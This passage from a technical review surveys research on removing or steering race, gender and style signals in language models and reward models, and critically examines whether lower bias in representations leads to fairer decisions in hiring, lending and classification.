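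MMLU accuracy fell by less than 0.5 points in Mistral and Gemma-2 but by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the Gemma-3 models. Setting the projections to zero worked for Mistral and Gemma-2 in preliminary tests but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect this happened because Gemma-3's vectors are unusually long, which would fit Marshall and colleagues' argument about the origin.

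Correcting bias cannot fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's interview rate, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates under realistic prompts mainly to it. With two equal groups and a race gap of 12 points, raising everyone to the favoured group's rate would add 6 points to the average. Closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would bring the total to 12. The edit must therefore also have made this model more lenient in general, which matters to an employer with a fixed number of interview slots.

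### Race subspaces that fail in a new format

Earlier work on smaller models found much weaker transfer. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B decide on invented university and job applicants whose names suggested one of four racial groups. Their bias score is the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decision across the four groups for the same qualifications, multiplied by 100 and averaged over applicants. It ranges from 0, for equal treatment, to 50.

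Nguyen and Tan located race with distributed alignment search. This method looks for a subspace, or set of directions, whose contents can be copied from one applicant's vector to another's and should then change the decision as if the names had been swapped. In Gemma, the best subspace took up 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in the last token's vector at one layer, and copying its contents produced the expected decision 85% of the time. Nguyen and Tan then replaced the contents of the race subspace with the average over all races.

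| Where they tested the edit on Gemma | Bias score | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.54 → 5.75 | 55% → 60% |
| Hiring | 8.55 → 5.31 | 64% → 67% |
| Hiring, with the admissions subspace | 7.28 → 2.67 | 66% → 70% |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 → 3.11 | 41% → 4% |
| Admissions, race stated in the profile | 22.32 → 4.83 | 54% → 74% |

The edit carried over from admissions to hiring, but it failed when the same admissions profile appeared as a list. The bias score fell there only because Gemma rejected almost everyone. When the profile stated the applicant's race, replacing the whole vector with an average worked about as well, with a score of 5.05, so this result is little evidence about the race subspace. In Llama, the edit reduced bias in admissions by 32% but did not work for hiring or transfer usefully to other settings.

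When the subspace was set to zero instead, the admissions score fell to 2.60, but in hiring Gemma rejected every applicant, which gave it a bias score of 0. An audit that reports only the gap between groups would rate this model as fair, even though it is useless for hiring.

Karvonen and Marks's method may have transferred better because it removed only one direction per attribute, which disturbs each vector less, and did so at every token and layer. They also used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these explains the better transfer.

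### Side effects of steering features

Researchers can also look for directions without labelling groups in advance by training a sparse autoencoder. This network learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each vector from a few of them. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. It added a multiple of each feature to the model's vectors and measured the effect on the model's answers to BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes.

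Accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly stable for multiples between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. Within the range, the effects were hard to predict from a feature's label, which describes the texts in which the feature is active and may not match the effect of turning it up. Raising the multiple from −5 to 5 for a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%.

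Two features reduced bias across all nine categories in BBQ. At a multiple of 5, a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall score by about 3% and the age score by 17%, without lowering accuracy on the questions. A feature for neutrality had a similar effect on bias but may have reduced accuracy slightly. In limited experiments on political questions, Anthropic also found that changing the prompt had comparable side effects.

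Steering vectors tuned on one benchmark may also do little on another. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues tuned vectors for eight kinds of social bias on BBQ. Results improved by 12.8% on BBQ but only 1% on StereoSet, another test of stereotypes.

### Style features in reward models

Sparse features allow a more targeted edit of reward models, which developers would otherwise have to retrain with an information penalty. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to stop these models from rewarding answers for their formatting. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one with headings, bold type and similar markup and one in plain text. They chose the ten features most strongly and consistently active on the formatted versions. When the reward model scores an answer, the method sets these features to zero and rebuilds the vectors from the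 rest. Zero is an ordinary value for a feature, since only about 34 to 50 features were active at a time in the layers they edited.

Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the better formatting, and fell by 5.1 points on easy pairs, where the right answer has it. Some loss on easy pairs was expected, because choosing the better-formatted answer is a shortcut to the right one. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point on pairs with equal formatting, which are the fairest measure of damage.

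Features chosen on one reward model worked less well on others. When Sun and colleagues took features from one model, Skywork, and suppressed them in another, Tulu, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but accuracy on easy pairs fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and overall accuracy fell by 6.5 points.

Sun and colleagues conclude that sparse features are necessary, because subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%. In Skywork, this subtraction raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.3% to 81.5% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.9% to 20.8%, as if the model had started to prefer plain text. This comparison is weak support for their conclusion, because subtracting the same vector from every answer (additive steering) leaves the difference between formatted and plain answers unchanged at the edited layer. A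 comparison with LEACE or a midpoint edit would better test whether sparse features are needed.

### When random directions also reduce bias

A bias score can fall even if an edit uses the wrong direction. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, studied four families of cognitive bias in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. One family covers social stereotypes, and the others include errors such as choosing whichever option comes first. For each family, they wrote pairs of prompts that encouraged or discouraged the bias, averaged the differences between the vectors each pair produced, and subtracted a multiple of that average while the model ran.

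Steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama's average score across 25 tests of ability fell by less than 1 point. Qwen's fell by only 0.3 points when it was steered against social stereotypes, but by 19.0 points when it was steered against errors of judgement, which required much stronger edits.

However, random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions reduced it only 1.6% more. A direction learned for one family also worked almost as well on the others. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model's usual answers rather than from removing a representation of the bias. This objection applies less to Karvonen and Marks's results, because they measured a gap between matched applicants and checked that interview rates stayed similar under simple prompts. A random-direction control would still have strengthened their case.

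Huang and colleagues' first probes separated biased from control prompts more than 99% of the time. The researchers found that these probes had learned to detect an instruction to avoid bias, which appeared only in the control prompts. They rewrote the prompts so that both versions had an instruction of the same form. The two versions still give opposite advice, so the learned direction could partly represent the advice rather than the bias.

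### Strengthening neurons that recognise bias

In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) reduce bias by strengthening some of a model's neurons instead of suppressing them. Their method, KnowBias, starts with yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is racial bias to believe that one race is better at solving problems. It estimates how much each neuron contributes to the correct answers and selects those that contribute strongly across many questions. KnowBias then multiplies the selected neurons' values by a constant while the model runs. The method worked with only forty-five questions about race, gender and religion.

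Pan and colleagues compared KnowBias with seven other methods on three small Llama and Qwen models. KnowBias had the best average rank across the bias tests on every model, between 1.8 and 2.3. CRISPR, a method that switches off neurons associated with biased answers, ranked between 5.1 and 5.6. Strengthening the same number of randomly chosen neurons worked much worse than KnowBias, so the choice of neurons mattered.

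In the two larger models, the method lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 3.8 points on all four tests of reasoning and knowledge. It also worsened some bias scores, including those for gender and religion in Llama 3.1 8B on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark that compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones.

A model's bias score can also improve when its answers get worse. StereoSet rewards a model for giving stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations equal probability. In one example, KnowBias lowered the probability the model gave to a man taking food to a homeless shelter from 84% to 50%, and raised the probability it gave to him looking for a car to steal from 11% to 50%. The benchmark counts this as an improvement, although the criminal stereotype became more than four times as likely.

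KnowBias shows that a model can score better on bias tests without losing information about the bias. This agrees with Mendelson and Belinkov's finding that BERT became more robust while shortcuts became easier to extract. It also suggests that removing too much of this information is risky, since a model that cannot represent race may be unable to recognise a racist claim.

But recognising racial bias is different from detecting that an applicant is Black. An edit could stop a hiring model from using an applicant's race in its decisions without removing its ability to recognise racial bias. Pan and colleagues tested answers to benchmark questions, not decisions about matched applicants, and they did not compare LEACE or affine concept editing. Their results are therefore evidence against switching off neurons associated with bias, but not against moving an applicant's race or gender signal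 to a neutral value.

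## Whether less bias in the representation means less bias in decisions

Karvonen and Marks edited a model's vectors and then measured its hiring decisions. Researchers studying biased representations often don't measure decisions. They report a lower bias score and assume that fairer decisions will follow. This assumption is logically justified in one special case, and experiments on the other cases have produced conflicting results.

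### What independence guarantees

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of applicants in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Here A is the group and Ŷ is the decision, with 1 for approval. Equalised odds compares only applicants with the same true outcome Y, which is 1 for those who would repay and 0 for those who would default:

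P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

In the erasure experiments, the prediction gaps measure departures from demographic parity, and the recognition gaps measure departures from equal true positive rates, which are one part of equalised odds.

If a representation is independent of the group, so is anything a head computes from it. Every head therefore satisfies demographic parity, but it may not satisfy equalised odds. Suppose the representation contains a single yes-or-no feature, which is "yes" for 45 of the 100 applicants in each group, and a bank approves those applicants.

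| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Approved | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Approved among those who would default | 0 of 40 (0%) | 15 of 70 (21%) |

The approval rates match, but a quarter of the reliable borrowers in group 1 are turned away and none in group 2. A different head cannot solve this problem. Let t be the approval rate among people who would repay, f the rate among people who would default, and p the share who would repay. A group's overall approval rate is then

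f + p(t − f)

Equalised odds requires the bank to approve reliable borrowers at the same rate, t, in both groups, and defaulters at the same rate, f. Since the share of reliable borrowers, p, is 0.6 in one group and 0.3 in the other, the groups' overall approval rates then differ by 0.3(t − f). A classifier built on a representation that is independent of group satisfies demographic parity, which requires this difference to be zero. So t must equal f, and the bank would approve defaulters as often as reliable borrowers. When base rates differ, no useful classifier built on such a representation can satisfy equalised odds.

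The guarantee of demographic parity is also narrow. It covers only people drawn from the population in which the representation is independent of the protected attribute, and only prediction heads that receive no other input. It no longer holds if the encoder is fine-tuned, because the encoder then computes new vectors from text that may still contain "she" or "husband". Partial removal gives a much weaker assurance. In Han and colleagues' experiment with tweets, for example, repeated projection removed about half of the leakage of dialect but only about a fifth of the gap in decisions. Most studies of whether changes in representations carry over to decisions start from an even weaker criterion, such as a score for stereotyped associations, which can be zero even when the representation reveals everyone's gender.

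### Association scores as predictors

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT, the cosine-based association score, predicts bias in applications. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors and varied their bias either by rebalancing the training text or by moving the trained vectors, for example pushing "she" and "housekeeper" apart to reduce bias or together to increase it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues avoided projecting out a gender direction because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that this leaves a word's neighbours mostly unchanged.

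A new network was trained on each set of vectors, which were kept fixed. The tasks were resolving pronouns in English and detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The gap between groups was measured in precision (the share of the network's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

Across hundreds of models, bias in the embeddings did not consistently correlate with bias in decisions. In pronoun resolution with word2vec, embedding bias had a moderate positive correlation with the gaps in both precision and recall, but with fastText there was no correlation. In English hate speech detection, the correlation with the recall gap was positive when the vectors were moved after training and negative when the training text was rebalanced. Spanish hate speech detection showed no overall positive correlation for bias against women or migrants. The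 choice of embedding could also reverse the direction of the bias. Before any modification, precision in English was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than at women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

The word lists in this test did not always match the task. The English lists linked gender to careers, science, art and family. These links are relevant to WinoBias, whose sentences are about occupations, but it is hard to see why an association between women and family would affect the detection of hateful tweets. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the tasks' own test data. The correlation with bias was then moderate to high for WinoBias, but still weak or absent for hate speech. Even at a WEAT score of 0, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall,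 differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 models whose vectors depend on context, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Their two main intrinsic scores were CEAT, which adapts WEAT to contextual vectors, and ILPS, which measures how much naming a group raises the probability of words such as "happy". They measured extrinsic bias in toxicity classifiers and in the toxicity and sentiment of generated text. They calculated how much each score varied across genders, races or religions, then checked whether models with more variation on one score also had more on another.

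The 24 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 were negative. Cao and colleagues suspected that some pairs of scores measured different things, since CEAT measures associations between groups and pleasant or unpleasant words, not toxic ones. When they replaced those words with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic ones, eight of the nine correlations with toxicity measures rose and one stayed the same. The correlation with gender bias in generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91, but most of the others were still too weak to be significant.

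Extrinsic scores can be unstable too. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's sampling temperature, which makes its text more varied, from 0.5 to 1.0, the share of negative sentences rose from 4.6% to 15.6% on the same five prompts. Only 12 of the 19 models were suited to generating text, so the correlations for that task cover only those 12. In a smaller comparison of five models on Bias in Bios, Delobelle and colleagues found a strong correlation for one variant of WEAT and a weaker one for CrowS-Pairs. With so few models, the comparison mainly shows that the choice of score matters.

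### Debiasing a model before fine-tuning

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested what happens when a developer debiases a single model, which correlations across models cannot show. They changed RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, in several ways, fine-tuned each version, and measured bias before and after.

One task was predicting people's occupations from the biographies in Bias in Bios, with the pronouns removed. Bias before fine-tuning was measured as the model's preference for "she" or "he" in sentences naming an occupation, and bias afterwards as the rate at which it correctly identified women's occupations divided by the rate for men's. The other task was classifying Wikipedia comments as toxic. Bias before fine-tuning was measured by the negative words RoBERTa associated with 50 identity terms, such as "gay", and bias afterwards by how often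 the classifier wrongly flagged comments containing those terms.

Their most extreme intervention replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, which removes any stereotype learned in pretraining. After fine-tuning, the occupation gaps still correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained model. The debiasing method SentDebias, which subtracts a vector's projection onto estimated bias directions, lowered the pronoun preference as intended. But at every strength they tried, the classifier still recognised male surgeons at about 1.3 times the rate of female surgeons.

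The toxicity task was a partial exception. Random weights or added noise slightly reduced the typical bias, but not the largest biases, such as the one against "gay". The model with random weights was only 67.4% accurate, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained model, so its smaller bias is not clearly an improvement.

Without any intervention, bias before fine-tuning correlated with bias after it, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. Steed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to a common cause, since both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data associate nursing with women. In their regression, a 10% increase in the share of women's biographies within an occupation went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of recognition rates. Lowering the pronoun preference by as much as SentDebias did for nurses changed the ratio by only 0.5%, and in the opposite direction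 from what would be expected if bias transferred to the fine-tuned model.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had more success with a different kind of debiasing. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while reducing its bias, then discarded the head and fine-tuned the encoder on another task without debiasing. For hate speech, they penalised the model when deleting a word such as "Muslim" changed its prediction. For gender, they trained the encoder against an adversary. They tried both methods for dialect, and the table gives the adversarial result.

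| First task → second task | Measure of bias on the second task | Second task only | First task without debiasing | First task with debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab posts → more Gab posts | False positive gap | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 |
| Stormfront posts → Gab posts | False positive gap | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Gab posts → Stormfront posts | False positive gap | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Toxic tweets → another set of toxic tweets | Accuracy on tweets in African-American English | 78.8% | 79.0% | 81.2% |
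| Occupations → pronoun resolution | Gap in F1 on WinoBias | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

The false positive gap is the sum of the absolute differences between each group term's false positive rate and the overall rate, so lower is better. The accuracy in the fourth row is calculated with "harmless" as the correct label for every tweet, so higher is better.

Debiasing clearly carried over to new posts from the same source. In transfer between the two hate speech datasets, most of the improvement came from training on another dataset, with or without debiasing. Debiasing lowered the false positive gap by a further 1.8 and 1.4 points, less than the variation between runs. In pronoun resolution, training on the first task increased the bias, and debiasing undid only part of the increase. For hate speech, debiasing directly on the final task worked much better, with false positive gaps of 4.2 on Gab and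 3.8 on Stormfront.

Freezing the debiased encoder to preserve the benefit had mixed results. It reduced bias when the model moved from Stormfront to Gab, but when the model moved from one set of tweets to another, accuracy on tweets in African-American English fell from 81.2% to 64.8%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder has less capacity to learn the new task, so the classifier relies on simple, misleading clues.

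SentDebias removes directions from the vectors, and later fine-tuning can restore the information. Jin and colleagues instead trained the whole network to give less weight to certain words while it learned a similar task. They found that further training then also changed the influence of those words less. Their results show that a trained change in how much weight a model gives to words can partly survive fine-tuning. They did not probe the representation, so the results give little evidence about what information it contains.

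### Superficial debiasing

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, asked the reverse question. They reduced bias in decisions by changing the fine-tuning data, then checked whether the representations had changed too. They used compression to measure how easily a probe could extract gender, and compared this measure with CEAT.

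They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from four versions of Bias in Bios. The original had unequal numbers of women and men within occupations. Two versions evened out these numbers, one by repeating biographies (oversampling) and the other by dropping some (subsampling). The fourth had no first names or gendered words. They measured bias in decisions mainly by the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and how much better the model recognised women than men in that occupation. A correlation near 0 means that errors do not follow the stereotype.

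They then froze each encoder, discarded its head and trained a new head on the original data. If debiasing had changed only the head, the bias should return.

| Fine-tuning data | Compression of gender | CEAT | Bias in decisions | Bias with a new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
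| Gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling more than halved the bias in decisions, but gender remained almost as extractable as in the ordinary model, and a new head brought most of the bias back. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. CEAT did not detect it, since its scores did not differ significantly between the four models.

Debiasing only the head can work well as long as nobody replaces it. In one experiment, training only a head on the subsampled data and leaving pretrained RoBERTa unchanged gave a bias measure of 0.15. That encoder had a gender compression of 10.12, the highest in the experiment, which means that a probe could easily extract gender from its representations.

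These results are weaker evidence that low extractability leads to fair decisions. Removing gendered words lowered compression to 1.70, but this model's bias with a new head was 0.71, about the same as the subsampled model's 0.70. The model with the least extractable gender regained the least bias mainly because it had lost little.

The link was clearer in pronoun resolution. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training texts lowered compression from 1.98 to 1.50 and the F1 gap on WinoBias from 6.6 to 2.3 points. Training a new head on the original data raised the gap only to 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the ordinary model. Removing names alone slightly increased both compression and the gap.

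Differences in compression explained 82% of the variation in this gap between models, and 71% after retraining. CEAT explained 25% before retraining and less than 1% after. However, the 82% mostly reflects the difference between two clusters. The models trained on gender-swapped texts had low compression and small gaps, and the rest had high values for both. For occupations, compression explained only 5% of the variation in the main bias measure before retraining and 30% after. This increase is consistent with extractability being a better predictor of the bias a new head could learn than of bias in current decisions.

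Orgad and colleagues measured compression on the same data they used to test decisions, and the link between compression and bias in decisions may depend on this. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated their correlation tests but measured the representations on WinoBias sentences instead of the task's own data. The correlation disappeared, with 2.5% of the variation explained. A score that works only when measured on the task's own data is of limited help to a developer releasing a general-purpose model, who does not know which texts others will use it on.

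The effect of rebalancing is also unresolved. Steed and colleagues found that it hardly changed RoBERTa's occupation gaps, whereas Orgad and colleagues found a large drop. The results may differ because Steed and colleagues had already removed the pronouns. Rebalancing makes "she" useless as a clue to the occupation in full biographies, but in scrubbed ones the model has only subtler clues, which may still differ between women and men in the same job.

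### Prompting without new training

People now often adapt a language model by prompting it, which leaves its weights unchanged. Sivakumar and colleagues found that gender bias in a prompted model's answers closely follows the bias in its own continuations. For each of 40 occupations in WinoBias, they measured how much more often a model chose the occupation when the sentence contained a male pronoun rather than a female one. They measured this first in the model's continuations and then in its answers to multiple-choice prompts. The correlation between the two was at least 0.94 in all four models.

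On questions from BBQ, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic status, but fell as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation. The correlation was also high for gender in versions of Mistral and Falcon without instruction tuning (training to follow requests).

A high correlation shows that the same occupations are biased in the same direction, but not that the bias is equally large. In Llama 3 70B, a simple prompt reduced the average size of the bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, while the correlation was still 0.94. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1.

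A prompt can also reverse the pattern without changing the weights. Sivakumar and colleagues claimed in Llama 3 8B's prompt that most people in an occupation were of the less stereotypical gender. The average bias fell from 27.8% to 9.3%, and the correlation became −0.47. Llama's decisions changed even though its own preferences had not. The remedy was unreliable, however. A stronger version, with "all" in place of "most", left the correlation at 0.87 in Falcon 40B.

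Sivakumar and colleagues recommend building fairer pretrained models, but they make no causal claim. Their main experiment did not debias a model and then examine its decisions, so the recommendation needs a different kind of test.

### Balancing a model's stereotypes

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) carries out such a test with a method called FACU. Models answer questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The stereotype gap is the difference between the probabilities of the two answers, after rescaling them to add up to 1. On average, Llama 3.1 8B gives the stereotyped answer 0.78 and the other 0.22, a gap of 0.56.

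FACU fine-tunes the whole model to lower the probability of the stereotyped answer, raise that of the other answer, reduce the squared difference between the two probabilities, and keep responses to neutral prompts close to the original model's. Penalising the difference prevents overcorrection. Without this penalty, Gemma 2 2B gave the anti-stereotypical answer a probability of 1.00.

The gap fell from 0.560 to 0.059 in Llama, from 0.614 to 0.092 in Gemma and from 0.418 to 0.029 in Phi-3 Mini. The models predicted ordinary text about as well as before. On CrowS-Pairs, which FACU had not trained on, the improvement was smaller, from 0.616 to 0.427 in Llama and from 0.631 to 0.600 in Phi-3 Mini.

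Arzaghi and colleagues then fine-tuned the original and FACU versions of three models on descriptions of people to predict employment in Utah, income above $50,000 and credit risk. They measured the gaps in demographic parity, equalised odds and accuracy between women and men. FACU narrowed the gap in 23 of the 27 comparisons across the three models, three datasets and three measures. The table shows some of the results, where lower is fairer.

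| Model | Employment, demographic parity | Income, demographic parity | Credit, demographic parity | Credit, equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.050 → 0.118 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.107 → 0.078 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.075 → 0.073 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.138 → 0.070 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

The largest reversals were in the German Credit data. Llama's gap in demographic parity more than doubled, and its gap in equalised odds rose by 0.11. The dataset contains only 1,000 people, so these results are noisy, as are the large improvements for Phi. All the fine-tuned models were less accurate on this dataset than a simple logistic regression, which reached 73.8%.

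On the two larger datasets, the improvements are consistent but small. FACU removed 89% of Llama's stereotype gap but only 2% of its gap in demographic parity on income. Arzaghi and colleagues report significant improvements in demographic parity and equalised odds (p = 0.019 for each) but not in accuracy parity (p = 0.089). The test counts only how many of nine comparisons improved, so an improvement of 0.002 counts as much as one of 0.068. It also treats the nine comparisons as independent, although they share models and datasets.

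The small effect is unsurprising because the income descriptions state each person's sex. Even a model that associates neither women nor men with struggling with loans can still learn from the fine-tuning data that the men described there earn more.

In a second set of tests, Arzaghi and colleagues froze the models and trained only a logistic regression on their vectors. FACU improved the results in 24 of the 27 comparisons, and the three exceptions were all Gemma's results on German Credit. Combining FACU with extra training examples in which each person's gender was switched reduced the demographic parity gap on employment from 0.071–0.084 to 0.014–0.016, while either method alone left it at 0.054 or more. The combination made little difference to the income gaps.

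### Why the studies disagree

The studies used different measures of bias, adapted their models in different ways and compared different things.

| Study | Bias measured before adaptation | Adaptation | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Cosines between word vectors | New network on fixed vectors | Edited versions of the vectors |
| Cao and colleagues | Cosines; word probabilities | Fine-tuning; text generation | Up to 19 different models |
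| Steed and colleagues | Word probabilities | Fine-tuning | One model before and after changes; occupations or identity terms |
| Jin and colleagues | Behaviour on an earlier task | Fine-tuning | Models with and without earlier debiasing |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Probabilities of occupations | Prompting | Occupations within one model |
| Arzaghi and colleagues | Probabilities of "women" and "men" | Fine-tuning; new head on fixed vectors | One model before and after FACU |

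Fine-tuning cannot explain the negative result of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, because they kept the vectors fixed. A mismatch between the score and the task is the more likely reason, at least for pronoun resolution, where matching the words produced a correlation. A bias score can also fall for reasons unrelated to fairness. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which lower scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs could accompany changes in a model's ability to predict text.

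Fine-tuning better explains why Steed and colleagues found a weaker link than Sivakumar and colleagues between bias in a model's word probabilities and its later bias across occupations. The correlation was 0.43 after fine-tuning in the first study and at least 0.94 after prompting in the second. Fine-tuning exposes a model to thousands of labelled biographies with their own gender patterns, while a short prompt adds little information about occupations. However, the tasks also differed, and Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure and sentences before and after prompting, which by itself raises the correlation.

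Neither of the two recent studies with positive results measured bias in hidden vectors. A model can give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers and still encode each applicant's gender perfectly. The tests with frozen models confirm that FACU changes the vectors, but Arzaghi and colleagues did not probe how much information about gender remained. Their results are evidence that weakening a stereotype can make decisions slightly fairer, but not evidence that removing gender from a representation does.

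More direct evidence comes from studies that edit the vectors and then measure decisions without retraining the encoder. Obliviator narrowed the recognition gap for occupations, and the edit by Karvonen and Marks narrowed the gaps in hiring. In both cases, the final decisions were based on the edited vectors.
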